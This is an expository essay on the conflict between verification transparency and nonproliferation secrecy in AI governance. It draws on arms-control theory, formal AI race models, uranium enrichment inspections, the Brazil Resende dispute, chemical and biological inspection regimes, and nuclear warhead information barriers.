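# Transparency for Trust and Secrecy for Nonproliferation in AI

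## What outsiders need to see and what developers need to hide

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that host them, make claims that others have reason to check, such as that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon or that no secret project is under way. Checking requires transparency, meaning access to the facts behind the claim. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. In AI, this means restricting who can get certain models and the knowledge behind them. The two aims conflict because they often concern the same facts. A test report detailed enough to convince a foreign government that a model's safeguards work may also show a criminal where they are weak.

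The verifier is the party that checks a claim. It may be a rival state, a regulator, an outside reviewer or an international inspectorate. The operator is the developer, data centre owner or state under inspection.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list three inputs to an AI model. Data is the text and other media the model learns from. Algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working model. Compute is the hardware that does the calculating, mostly specialised chips in large data centres. During training, this hardware repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training,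 roughly indicates how capable the model will be, though better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in a smaller round of training called fine-tuning. Running the finished model is called inference.

These stages differ greatly in cost, and someone who steals a model's weights avoids the most expensive one. When Harack and colleagues wrote, creating one of the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while someone who already had the weights of a large open model could make small changes to it for thousands of dollars.

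An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It might be a set of virology questions or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. Some evaluations run automatically, while others need an expert to spend days trying prompts that might get past the model's safeguards. The result depends on how hard the testers try and whether the operator gave them the model it actually uses.

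A verifier could ask for six kinds of information, and they differ a good deal in what they give away.

| Information | What a verifier learns | What a copier, thief or attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels (a summary of what the model can do) | Whether the model crosses an agreed line, and how far ahead the operator is | Proof that the ability is within reach, and a target to aim for |
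| Test results (scores and records of attempts) | How good the evidence for the summary is, and where safeguards fail | A list of weak safeguards and of harmful tasks worth trying |
| Test contents (questions, answers, scoring) | Whether the test measures what the operator says it measures | The means to coach a model to pass; in biology or hacking, sometimes the hazardous knowledge itself |
| Training methods | Whether the operator followed rules on how to build the model | A cheaper route to a similar model, for anyone with chips |
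| Weights | Nearly everything: the verifier can run its own tests | The whole model, which a thief can fine-tune to remove its safeguards |
| Computing capacity (number, type and location of chips) | The largest training run that the operator could carry out | Little for a copier; a list of targets for a saboteur |

Someone can copy a model without stealing anything by training another model on its outputs. This method, called distillation, works through the same access that ordinary customers and outside testers use.

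Verifiers' requests grow because the claims they check are often negative. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving it lacks one may take a large amount of varied evidence. The same is true of proving that it has no secret team or undeclared training run. Inspectors get around this in part by starting from declared sites and counting an input whose total quantity is known. If a verifier knows how many advanced chips a country has and can account for what most of them are doing, the country can hide only a small project on the rest. The method fails if the country also makes chips in secret.

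### Two fears behind the secrecy

An operator may refuse a verifier's request out of fear of the verifier or of third parties that neither side controls. Discussions of AI secrecy often conflate these fears, but they call for different remedies.

The classic problem of arms control is that states fear the inspectors. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, yet after the 2003 invasion it turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction left. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein's government was protecting information about its security apparatus, which it believed the United States would use to help overthrow it. Promising such a government that inspectors will keep its secrets from outsiders does not help, because it fears what the inspectors' own side will do with them.

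Fear of third parties differs because rivals can share it. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of warheads at each other and still worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since neither wanted more states to have the bomb. In AI, the third party might be a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen, or a poorer state that wants a frontier model without paying to train one. The verifier can then be allowed to learn a great deal, as long as it guards what it learns. Three measures help a great deal with this, though none would have reassured Iraq: a small cleared team, a locked room, and a limit on who may use the model, which Anthropic imposed on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

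Commercial developers in a joint safety regime have both fears about one another, since each competitor is both a rival and a possible copier. An operator can also cite the risk of terrorism to justify secrecy when its real motive is less respectable. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, they would have revealed how weak its forces were. When an operator says it can't publish something for security reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind the claim.

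### How much transparency an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman ask why states rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and two states that both held back could often keep the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. They think a full explanation must also account for why states so often refuse to do so.

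In their formal model one state, B, may arm and another, A, watches. In each period B can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. A detects the attempt with probability τ. If B stays closed, A has only spies and satellites and τ is low; if B opens up, τ rises. B keeps to an agreement, rather than cheating in secret, when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

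S is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. A can give it to B as a reward for complying and withdraw it on discovering that B cheated. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the reward multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because A catches the attempt first. The right side is what B stands to gain. W is B's position in a conflict once it has the weapon, V is its position under punishment, and δ discounts the future. A higher τ makes the left side larger, so a deal can hold only if monitoring reaches some minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum is higher when B could arm quickly or when the weapon would matter a lot.

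There is also a maximum level of openness. Inspectors who look for one thing see others, and what they see may help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise not to exploit it. The security requirement is that openness stay below this level. An agreement with inspections can exist only if the minimum is below the maximum. The tension between the two is called the transparency-security tradeoff.

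In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring as much as they needed. Distrust therefore rules out arms control only when monitoring also reveals other information.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows the squeeze. Let t be the probability that the verifier detects cheating.

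- Cheating brings the operator a gain of 4, and detection brings a penalty of 10. Cheating stops paying when 10t is at least 4, so t must be at least 0.4.
- Disclosure costs the operator 10t, since closer inspection exposes more secrets, and the agreement is worth 3 to it. It will sign only if 10t is at most 3, so t can be at most 0.3.

No value of t satisfies both conditions, and the parties go without a deal even though both would like one. Now suppose that someone designs an inspection that gives the same chance of detection at half the cost in secrets. Disclosure costs 5t, the maximum rises to 0.6, and any t between 0.4 and 0.6 will do. At 0.5, say, the operator pays 2.5 in disclosure for an agreement worth 3, and a cheat would expect to lose 1. A stiffer penalty helps too, but less: raising it from 10 to 14 lowers the minimum only to about 0.29, which leaves a sliver below 0.3. (The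 example simplifies one thing. It treats leaked secrets as a plain cost to the operator, where Coe and Vaynman derive the maximum from the verifier's temptation to exploit them.)

The historical evidence fits the theory reasonably well. France and Britain could not agree on general inspections between the wars, but the great powers did limit the construction of capital ships, which they could count by espionage without inspections. Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases rather than how much arming the tradeoff caused, and in most of these negotiations the parties had other reasons to refuse.

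*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that better instruments may not solve the problem, because a sharper sensor detects more cheating but also collects more of everything else. In terms of the example, it makes a higher t available without reducing the exposure that comes with it. It helps if the operator can see for itself that the instrument is controlled, such as through a fixed resolution or a switch that lets both sides turn it off, and if the verifier is willing to reveal how it works. No instrument can help when the fact to be verified is itself the secret. An agreement that requires a state to list its bases gives its enemy that list. Similarly, no device can prove exactly how capable an AI model is and also hide how far ahead its operator has got.

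### Why AI is badly placed

The tradeoff is more severe for some technologies than for others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises two variables that Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed to capture this difference. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces.

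When a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, the verifier has to look more closely to tell them apart, so the minimum described above rises. When the technology is everywhere, a close look exposes many other things, so the maximum falls. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans, one on producing the explosive material for bombs and one on turning that material into weapons. The factories that produce the material are few, large and slow, and inspectors can visit them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a weapon is a small, quick job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search the bases to catch it.

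Vaynman and Volpe place AI at the bad end of both scales, in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A model that plans deliveries can also plan military supply, and the same data centre can serve both uses. They therefore dismiss proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. States tolerated IAEA inspectors because inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about tanks and aircraft. They argue that a verifier inspecting a general-purpose model would probably need its algorithms, training data and the plans for its use, and that no major power would hand those over.

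Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but dispute it for one important case, an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which makes it distinguishable. No economy depends on superintelligence, since it does not exist yet. A state could also keep its big training sites apart from the chips that serve its military, so that visitors to the sites would learn little about the military's chips.

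This narrows the question usefully, but the argument depends on facts that may change. Katzke and Futerman say that the task would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues take this as a working assumption, arguing that developers have already shown it is possible. The claim about integration is also doubtful. Vaynman and Volpe observe that AI development remains mostly commercial, and a company that trains frontier models also sells them, so an inspector at its data centre would be inside an ordinary business.

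Vaynman and Volpe think a verifier has to see the algorithms and data. Harack and colleagues disagree. They believe special hardware could confirm that a computation followed agreed rules without showing the computation to anyone, and that states could monitor data centres this way after a few years of serious work. They are much less hopeful about monitoring AI inside weapons.

### Whether openness calms a race

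Transparency can support an agreement, but many people also expect it to help without one. If rivals could see how far along everyone is, the reasoning goes, they would stop racing against imaginary opponents. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists hurried to build the first atomic bomb because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same RAND collection, likewise sees the main danger in a long period when states are unsure of each other's abilities.

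The first formal model of an AI race gave the opposite answer, that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up, teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

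Full knowledge of the gap between teams is harmless when the gap is wide but very dangerous when it is narrow. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and provides safety s. The team in second place can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth roughly s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − η)s, where η, the enmity between the teams, measures how much a team minds a safe victory by another team. The second team therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/η, so the leader protects its position by holding safety down to Δ/η. With full enmity (η = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the winner provides safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the gap is 1 instead, there is no danger.

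Ten years later Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, loosened the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, research involves luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. For example, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

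When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own, and the earlier result describes an extreme case.

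It is hard to say whether AI is that extreme case. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on an existing design, where effort predictably produces progress, and low decisiveness with a search through many uncertain ideas. Successive frontier models have looked more like improvements on an existing design, at least while more compute reliably produced better results. Vaynman and Volpe also expect no large gap between the major powers. If both impressions are right, AI meets the conditions under which exact public figures on capability do harm in the models.

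Some evidence from human subjects is less comforting than the theory. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns it is far behind eases off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Real players seem inclined to gamble on catching up. However, people in an idealised game are not governments, which have more than two options.

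In both formal models, the information is about capability, and nobody can make or check a promise about safety. Confirming that a rival is keeping to a safety rule provides a different kind of information, which gives the other side less reason to cut corners. The models therefore give a reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead, but little reason to oppose verifying that competitors follow safety rules.

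### Spying as reassurance

States already learn a good deal about each other without permission, and one uncomfortable argument holds that security good enough to prevent this makes the AI race worse. If a developer protects its weights and research so well that no foreign service can get in, the rival government can no longer find out what the developer has. A cautious government plans for bad possibilities, so even a modest chance that the other side is far ahead may be enough to make it speed up. The other side sees this and speeds up too. On this view, weak security at laboratories helps keep the peace. The interwar agreement on capital ships lends the argument some support, because espionage made that agreement possible.

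Stealing an AI model differs from counting a rival's warships because a spy who copies the model's weights gains the capability itself, and possibly a tool that speeds up the spy's own country's AI research. A developer with a year's lead can also use some of that time for testing, or its government can use some of it to negotiate, but neither can safely do so once a rival has the weights. A laboratory that one foreign intelligence service can break into is probably open to others.

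The reply seems the stronger of the two arguments on weights. It is weaker on facts such as a project's size or the rough level of its models, where a leak reassures rivals and gives away little capability. Harack and colleagues add that outside surveillance gives no reliable view of what computations a state is running, so spying could not provide much assurance on the points that matter most. Tighter security still removes some of the information rivals now rely on, and something has to replace it. The obvious replacement is to let rivals query the model remotely, but they cannot tell whether they are talking to the operator's best model or a weaker one.

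*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a plan that depends on both visibility and security. It argues that the great powers can deter one another from a dash for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, which works only if each power can see a dangerous project in time to act. It also argues that they should keep advanced chips and model weights secure from terrorists and other rogue actors.

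In his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller cites the proposal when discussing the idea of deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack to reassure China. He doubts that this would be simple to arrange, because the facilities are large, many of them duplicate one another, and private firms own most of them. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. He notes more generally that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. A partial solution is to treat the two fears separately, by protecting weights as tightly as possible and disclosing the existence, size and purpose of large projects to the other great powers. Those powers would still be relying on what the operator chose to show them, unless they could check it.

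## Inspecting enrichment plants, and the biological inspections that were never agreed

For decades, inspectors have checked uranium enrichment plants even though the machinery is secret. A state that makes fuel for power stations has to show that it isn't also making material for bombs. The same machines can make both, and their owners don't want outsiders to study them.

Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the form of the element that sustains a chain reaction. According to Whitaker's *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, most power reactors need uranium enriched to 2 to 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

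A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine treats only a little gas and separates it only partly, so plants run many machines side by side as a stage and pass the enriched gas through a series of stages called a cascade. Enriched product leaves at one end of the cascade and depleted gas, known as tails, at the other.

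### Why the design is the danger

A plant with better enrichment machines needs far fewer stages. Whitaker compares machines by their separation factor, which is roughly the concentration of uranium-235 in the enriched stream divided by that in the depleted stream. Reaching 3 per cent takes hundreds of stages at a factor of 1.004, but only about ten at 1.5. A state with a good centrifuge design can therefore build a plant small enough to hide. A plant that has made ordinary reactor fuel has also done much of the enrichment needed for a weapon. By the standard formula, enriching to 4 per cent takes about three-fifths as much effort per kilogram of uranium-235 as enriching to 90 per cent.

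The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how valuable such a design was. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of URENCO, the joint enrichment company of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and his job included helping to translate German papers on its centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan later admitted providing enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as Squassoni and Fite recount in *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

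Khan learned the centrifuge designs while working for a supplier, and international inspectors had no part in the theft. But the case gave plant owners a respectable reason to keep visitors away from the machines. The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, and any of them might later work for a government that wanted centrifuges.

### Two hours' notice

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists the IAEA's goals for what its inspectors should be able to detect at an enrichment plant. Inspectors should discover within a month if the operator makes and diverts highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, the figures are 75 kg and a year. Inspectors should also notice if the operator misuses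 the plant, for instance by rearranging the cascades or feeding in undeclared uranium.

How much of the plant they had to see for this was disputed. In November 1980 six holders of centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia and the three URENCO countries) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution, sorted 290 combinations of instruments, locations and access rules for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and ended with ten candidate strategies. Under the most open strategy, inspectors would carry radiation detectors onto the cascade floor between once a week and once a month. Under the most closed, they would rely on detectors on the roof or behind ports in the wall and would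 seldom need to go in.

Access to the cascade floor gave inspectors the most information about cheating but also exposed the most technology. Under some compromises, inspectors stayed outside while plant staff installed sealed instruments or carried one around. These arrangements required inspectors to know where the instrument had been. Gordon and colleagues rejected a scheme in which an employee would carry the inspectors' camera around the building, because the operator could easily misrepresent its location or what it was filming. They kept fixed cameras as an option because inspectors could confirm for themselves where those were and what they covered.

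In early 1983 the project settled on letting inspectors into cascade halls occasionally, an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. An inspector may ask to enter a hall during a routine visit or on arriving without warning, and the operator must open it within two hours. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the expected frequency as 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. Those figures are for plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to supply roughly eight large reactors. Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive parts, but presumably not to rebuild a cascade and remove the evidence.

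Inside the hall, inspectors mainly check the pipes. They look for added points where gas could be fed in or drawn off, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and departures from the declared layout of the pipes between machines. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests fixed walking routes that let inspectors see the pipes but not the proprietary technology. It allows curtains or covers only where restricting inspectors' access would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in a store sealed by both the IAEA and the state.

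The inspectors also measure the enrichment of the product gas. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* reports that the project chose a go/no-go test for this. The inspector needs to learn only whether the gas is within the permitted range, much as with the information barriers later devised for warheads. The paper adds that the approach should apply equally to every technology holder, which mattered commercially because no company wanted to reveal more than its competitors did.

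Most of the assurance comes from outside the halls, where inspectors compare what goes into the plant with what comes out. They read the operator's records, weigh cylinders of uranium, measure the radiation from them and send samples to a laboratory. In the IAEA guidance, inspectors pick cylinders at random and weigh them on the operator's scale, which they can test with sealed check weights. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

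A small calculation shows how much this method can do without any knowledge of the centrifuges. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235. If the product is at 4 per cent and the tails are at 0.3 per cent, there should be 11.1 tonnes of product with 444 kg of uranium-235 and 88.9 tonnes of tails with 267 kg. An operator who has secretly drawn off enough for a bomb will be about 25 kg short, however the machines work. (In a real plant, measurement errors blur the result, and they grow with the amount of uranium handled.)

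### What the visits could miss

This arithmetic fails if the operator brings in undeclared uranium and removes everything made from it, because the declared books still balance. Boyer and colleagues report that the Hexapartite Project did not address this problem, and that in 2006 inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants as often as 17 to 21 times a year without any means of detecting low-enriched uranium made this way.

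Their remedy asks for more paperwork and better timing, with hardly any more access. Every day the operator would enter its cylinder movements in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", before knowing whether inspectors were about to come. The inspectors would arrive at random and compare the entries with the cylinders actually connected to the plant, while cameras watched for anyone hurriedly removing one. If undeclared cylinders are present for T days out of a possible T₀, and there are r random inspections, the chance of catching them is

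1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r.

In the worked example, the operator of a 1,000-tonne plant has understated its capacity by 20 per cent and secretly uses the surplus. The operator needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. Thirteen inspections, on days chosen from 351, give the IAEA about an even chance of catching the operator. Using less of the surplus would make detection more likely, because the cylinders would have to stay connected for longer.

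The same formula shows the limits of the 1983 agreement on its most important task. Suppose an operator spends one month making highly enriched uranium and then restores the pipes. Twelve random visits a year give a 65 per cent chance that at least one falls in that month, and four give only 29 per cent. Neither amounts to the "high confidence" that the IAEA wants. Environmental sampling, which the agency added in the 1990s, made infrequent visits much more useful without showing inspectors any more of the machines. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for stray particles of highly enriched uranium, which can remain after the operator has put everything back.

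### The screens at Resende

The two-hour rule became a problem in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The navy had designed the centrifuges, and Brazil said their magnetic bearings were a valuable commercial secret. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours would not give it enough time to shield the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. It had instead put up panels in front of the machines. Brazilian officials argued that inspectors could learn enough from what entered and left the plant.

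The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium. It was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out in a critical commentary, and if Brazil got a special rule, it might have been hard to refuse other countries the same. In April, inspectors arrived at Resende and found much of the equipment off limits, which began the standoff described in Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. In October, Brazil let them view the pipes and valves but kept other components covered. Both sides announced an agreement in principle in late November. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei was confident that the agreement would allow "credible inspections" and still protect commercial secrets.

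The published terms were vague. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil could apparently keep hiding the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The plan also added seals and surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, the Wisconsin Project doubted that Brazil really expected the IAEA to leak industrial designs and suspected that the panels hid where the centrifuges had come from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for URENCO. Germany wanted to try him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil maintained that the technology was its own. Odair Dias Gonçalves, president of its nuclear energy commission, told TerraDaily that inspectors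 had accepted the same panels at an earlier pilot plant. The Wisconsin Project did not think this settled the matter, because every plant has some uranium it can't account for, and at one the size of Resende the amount could be considerable.

Even if the suspicion about Schaab was right, it would not show that Brazil was making bombs. A state can run copied centrifuges for peaceful purposes, and uranium drawn off for a weapon would still have to pass through pipes that inspectors could watch. The panels are a bigger obstacle to estimating the plant's capacity. Squassoni and Fite note that the secrecy left the machines' efficiency unknown, and the calculation by Boyer and colleagues involves a cheating operator with more capacity than it admits. The extra surveillance at the feed and withdrawal points is therefore the most useful part of the compromise, since undeclared uranium would have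 to go through them. In 2005, Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to doubt Brazil's basic commitment to remaining without nuclear weapons, even though it had run a covert weapons programme until the late 1980s.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Panels and fixed routes are forms of managed access, in which the operator may cover or remove things, or limit where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for managed access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site on another member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that inspectors can come at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state can't refuse them.

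The host can, however, negotiate over what inspectors see. The convention's verification annex lets it remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, a company that covers the controls of a reactor vessel might offer a sample from the drain underneath.

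Negotiations over access can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, although they can watch the exits in the meantime. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the evidence that managed access works comes from practice exercises and routine visits to chemical plants. Managed access has never been tested against a determined cheat in a challenge inspection.

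### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it until, as Wasil and colleagues recount, defectors exposed the programme. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol to add a way to check compliance, and by the spring of 2001 they had a full draft from the chairman. Under it, states would declare their biodefence programmes, their high-containment laboratories and some other sites, such as vaccine plants. A small inspectorate would visit some of these at random and could investigate a facility after an accusation. Managed access would apply throughout.

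In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and threaten Western export controls on biological equipment. The negotiations collapsed, and that December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

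Wasil and colleagues attribute the American refusal to concern about proprietary information, but this is only part of the explanation. The American drug industry opposed routine visits with good reason, because a swab from a fermentation tank can pick up a living production strain, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Biodefence was at least as sensitive. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant for growing microbes, and were planning to make a modified strain of anthrax. Officials called the projects defensive, but declaring them would have invited awkward questions about whether the convention allowed them.

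Yet secrecy had not stopped the United States from accepting managed access in chemical plants four years earlier, though the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. In the biological case, Mahley's main complaint was that the visits would catch nobody, so exposing any secret would bring no benefit. Other disputes had already weakened the draft. Iran and several other states wanted the Western export controls removed, while Russia wanted agreed definitions and threshold quantities for dangerous agents. The new administration in Washington was also unenthusiastic about arms control treaties. Secrecy probably made the refusal easier, but better protection for secrets is unlikely to have saved the protocol.

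The draft's defenders included most European governments and Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's biodefence laboratory at Porton Down. They replied that nobody had promised certain detection, but that declarations and visits would make a cover story harder to maintain and that suspicions could be investigated. They also pointed out that the host would still control access, and that Britain and other countries had held practice inspections at biological plants without revealing commercial secrets. Several complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the measures that the United States then called too weak.

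Given the practice inspections, the draft's supporters had the stronger argument about commercial secrets, but they were less convincing about detection. A host that could prepare for a visit and limit what the inspectors saw would have had little trouble passing, and the supporters never showed how often a real violator would make a mistake.

### Why uranium was easier to check

Enrichment plants are easier to inspect than biological facilities because uranium has to enter and leave the plant and doesn't multiply, so inspectors can weigh it at both ends. Microbes can be grown from a sample too small to weigh usefully. A material balance therefore wouldn't reveal a missing vial, even though one vial may be enough to start a weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, distinguishability and integration, also suggest that enrichment is easier to inspect, but these physical details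 explain more of the difference.

In enrichment, the forbidden product also differs physically from the permitted one, so an instrument can identify uranium enriched to 90 per cent whatever the operator intends to do with it. A tank of anthrax might be for a weapon or for testing a vaccine, and to tell which, an inspector would need to look at the quantities, the other equipment and perhaps the research plans. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between, because many of their ingredients have peaceful uses but a finished nerve agent has few.

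Most importantly, inspectors at an enrichment plant can use a gas sample to measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, and they learn very little from it about how to build the centrifuge. A sample of a production strain would give an inspector the very thing the owner needs to keep secret, as would a copy of an AI model's weights.

These advantages apply only at plants that inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. To find hidden plants, the agency still relies partly on tips from national intelligence services, whose governments have their own interests.

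## Confirming a nuclear warhead without learning its design

Inspectors can measure the uranium in an enrichment plant without learning much about the centrifuges. But a warhead's nuclear material is part of its secret design, so nearly any measurement good enough to confirm that a warhead is real also reveals something about that design.

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers. Baker notes that inspections under them consisted largely of simple measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The inspectors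 did not have to confirm that the warheads were genuine.

Inspectors would have to confirm that warheads are real under a treaty that covered every warhead, including those in storage. Otherwise, a state that had promised to dismantle a thousand warheads could hand over a thousand dummies and keep the real ones.

The owner of a warhead cannot simply open the casing to confirm that it is real, because a rival could use what it saw to build better weapons or better defences. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also prevents this when inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons. Article I forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping states without them to make any, and Article II forbids the states without them from seeking or receiving that help. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that giving inspectors unrestricted access to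 warheads would breach these obligations. Brazil could have chosen to show inspectors its centrifuge bearings, but the treaty bars Britain from showing Norway the inside of a warhead, even if relations between them are good.

### A light instead of a reading

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and outputs only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, the two countries had more bomb material than they wanted and planned to put some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring. Thomas Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they needed a new system because some of the material would still be in classified forms. Shea (2001), who was then running the IAEA's side of the project, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that ordinary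 inspection was suitable only for material whose properties could no longer reveal weapon secrets. Reprocessing everything into that state first would have taken years.

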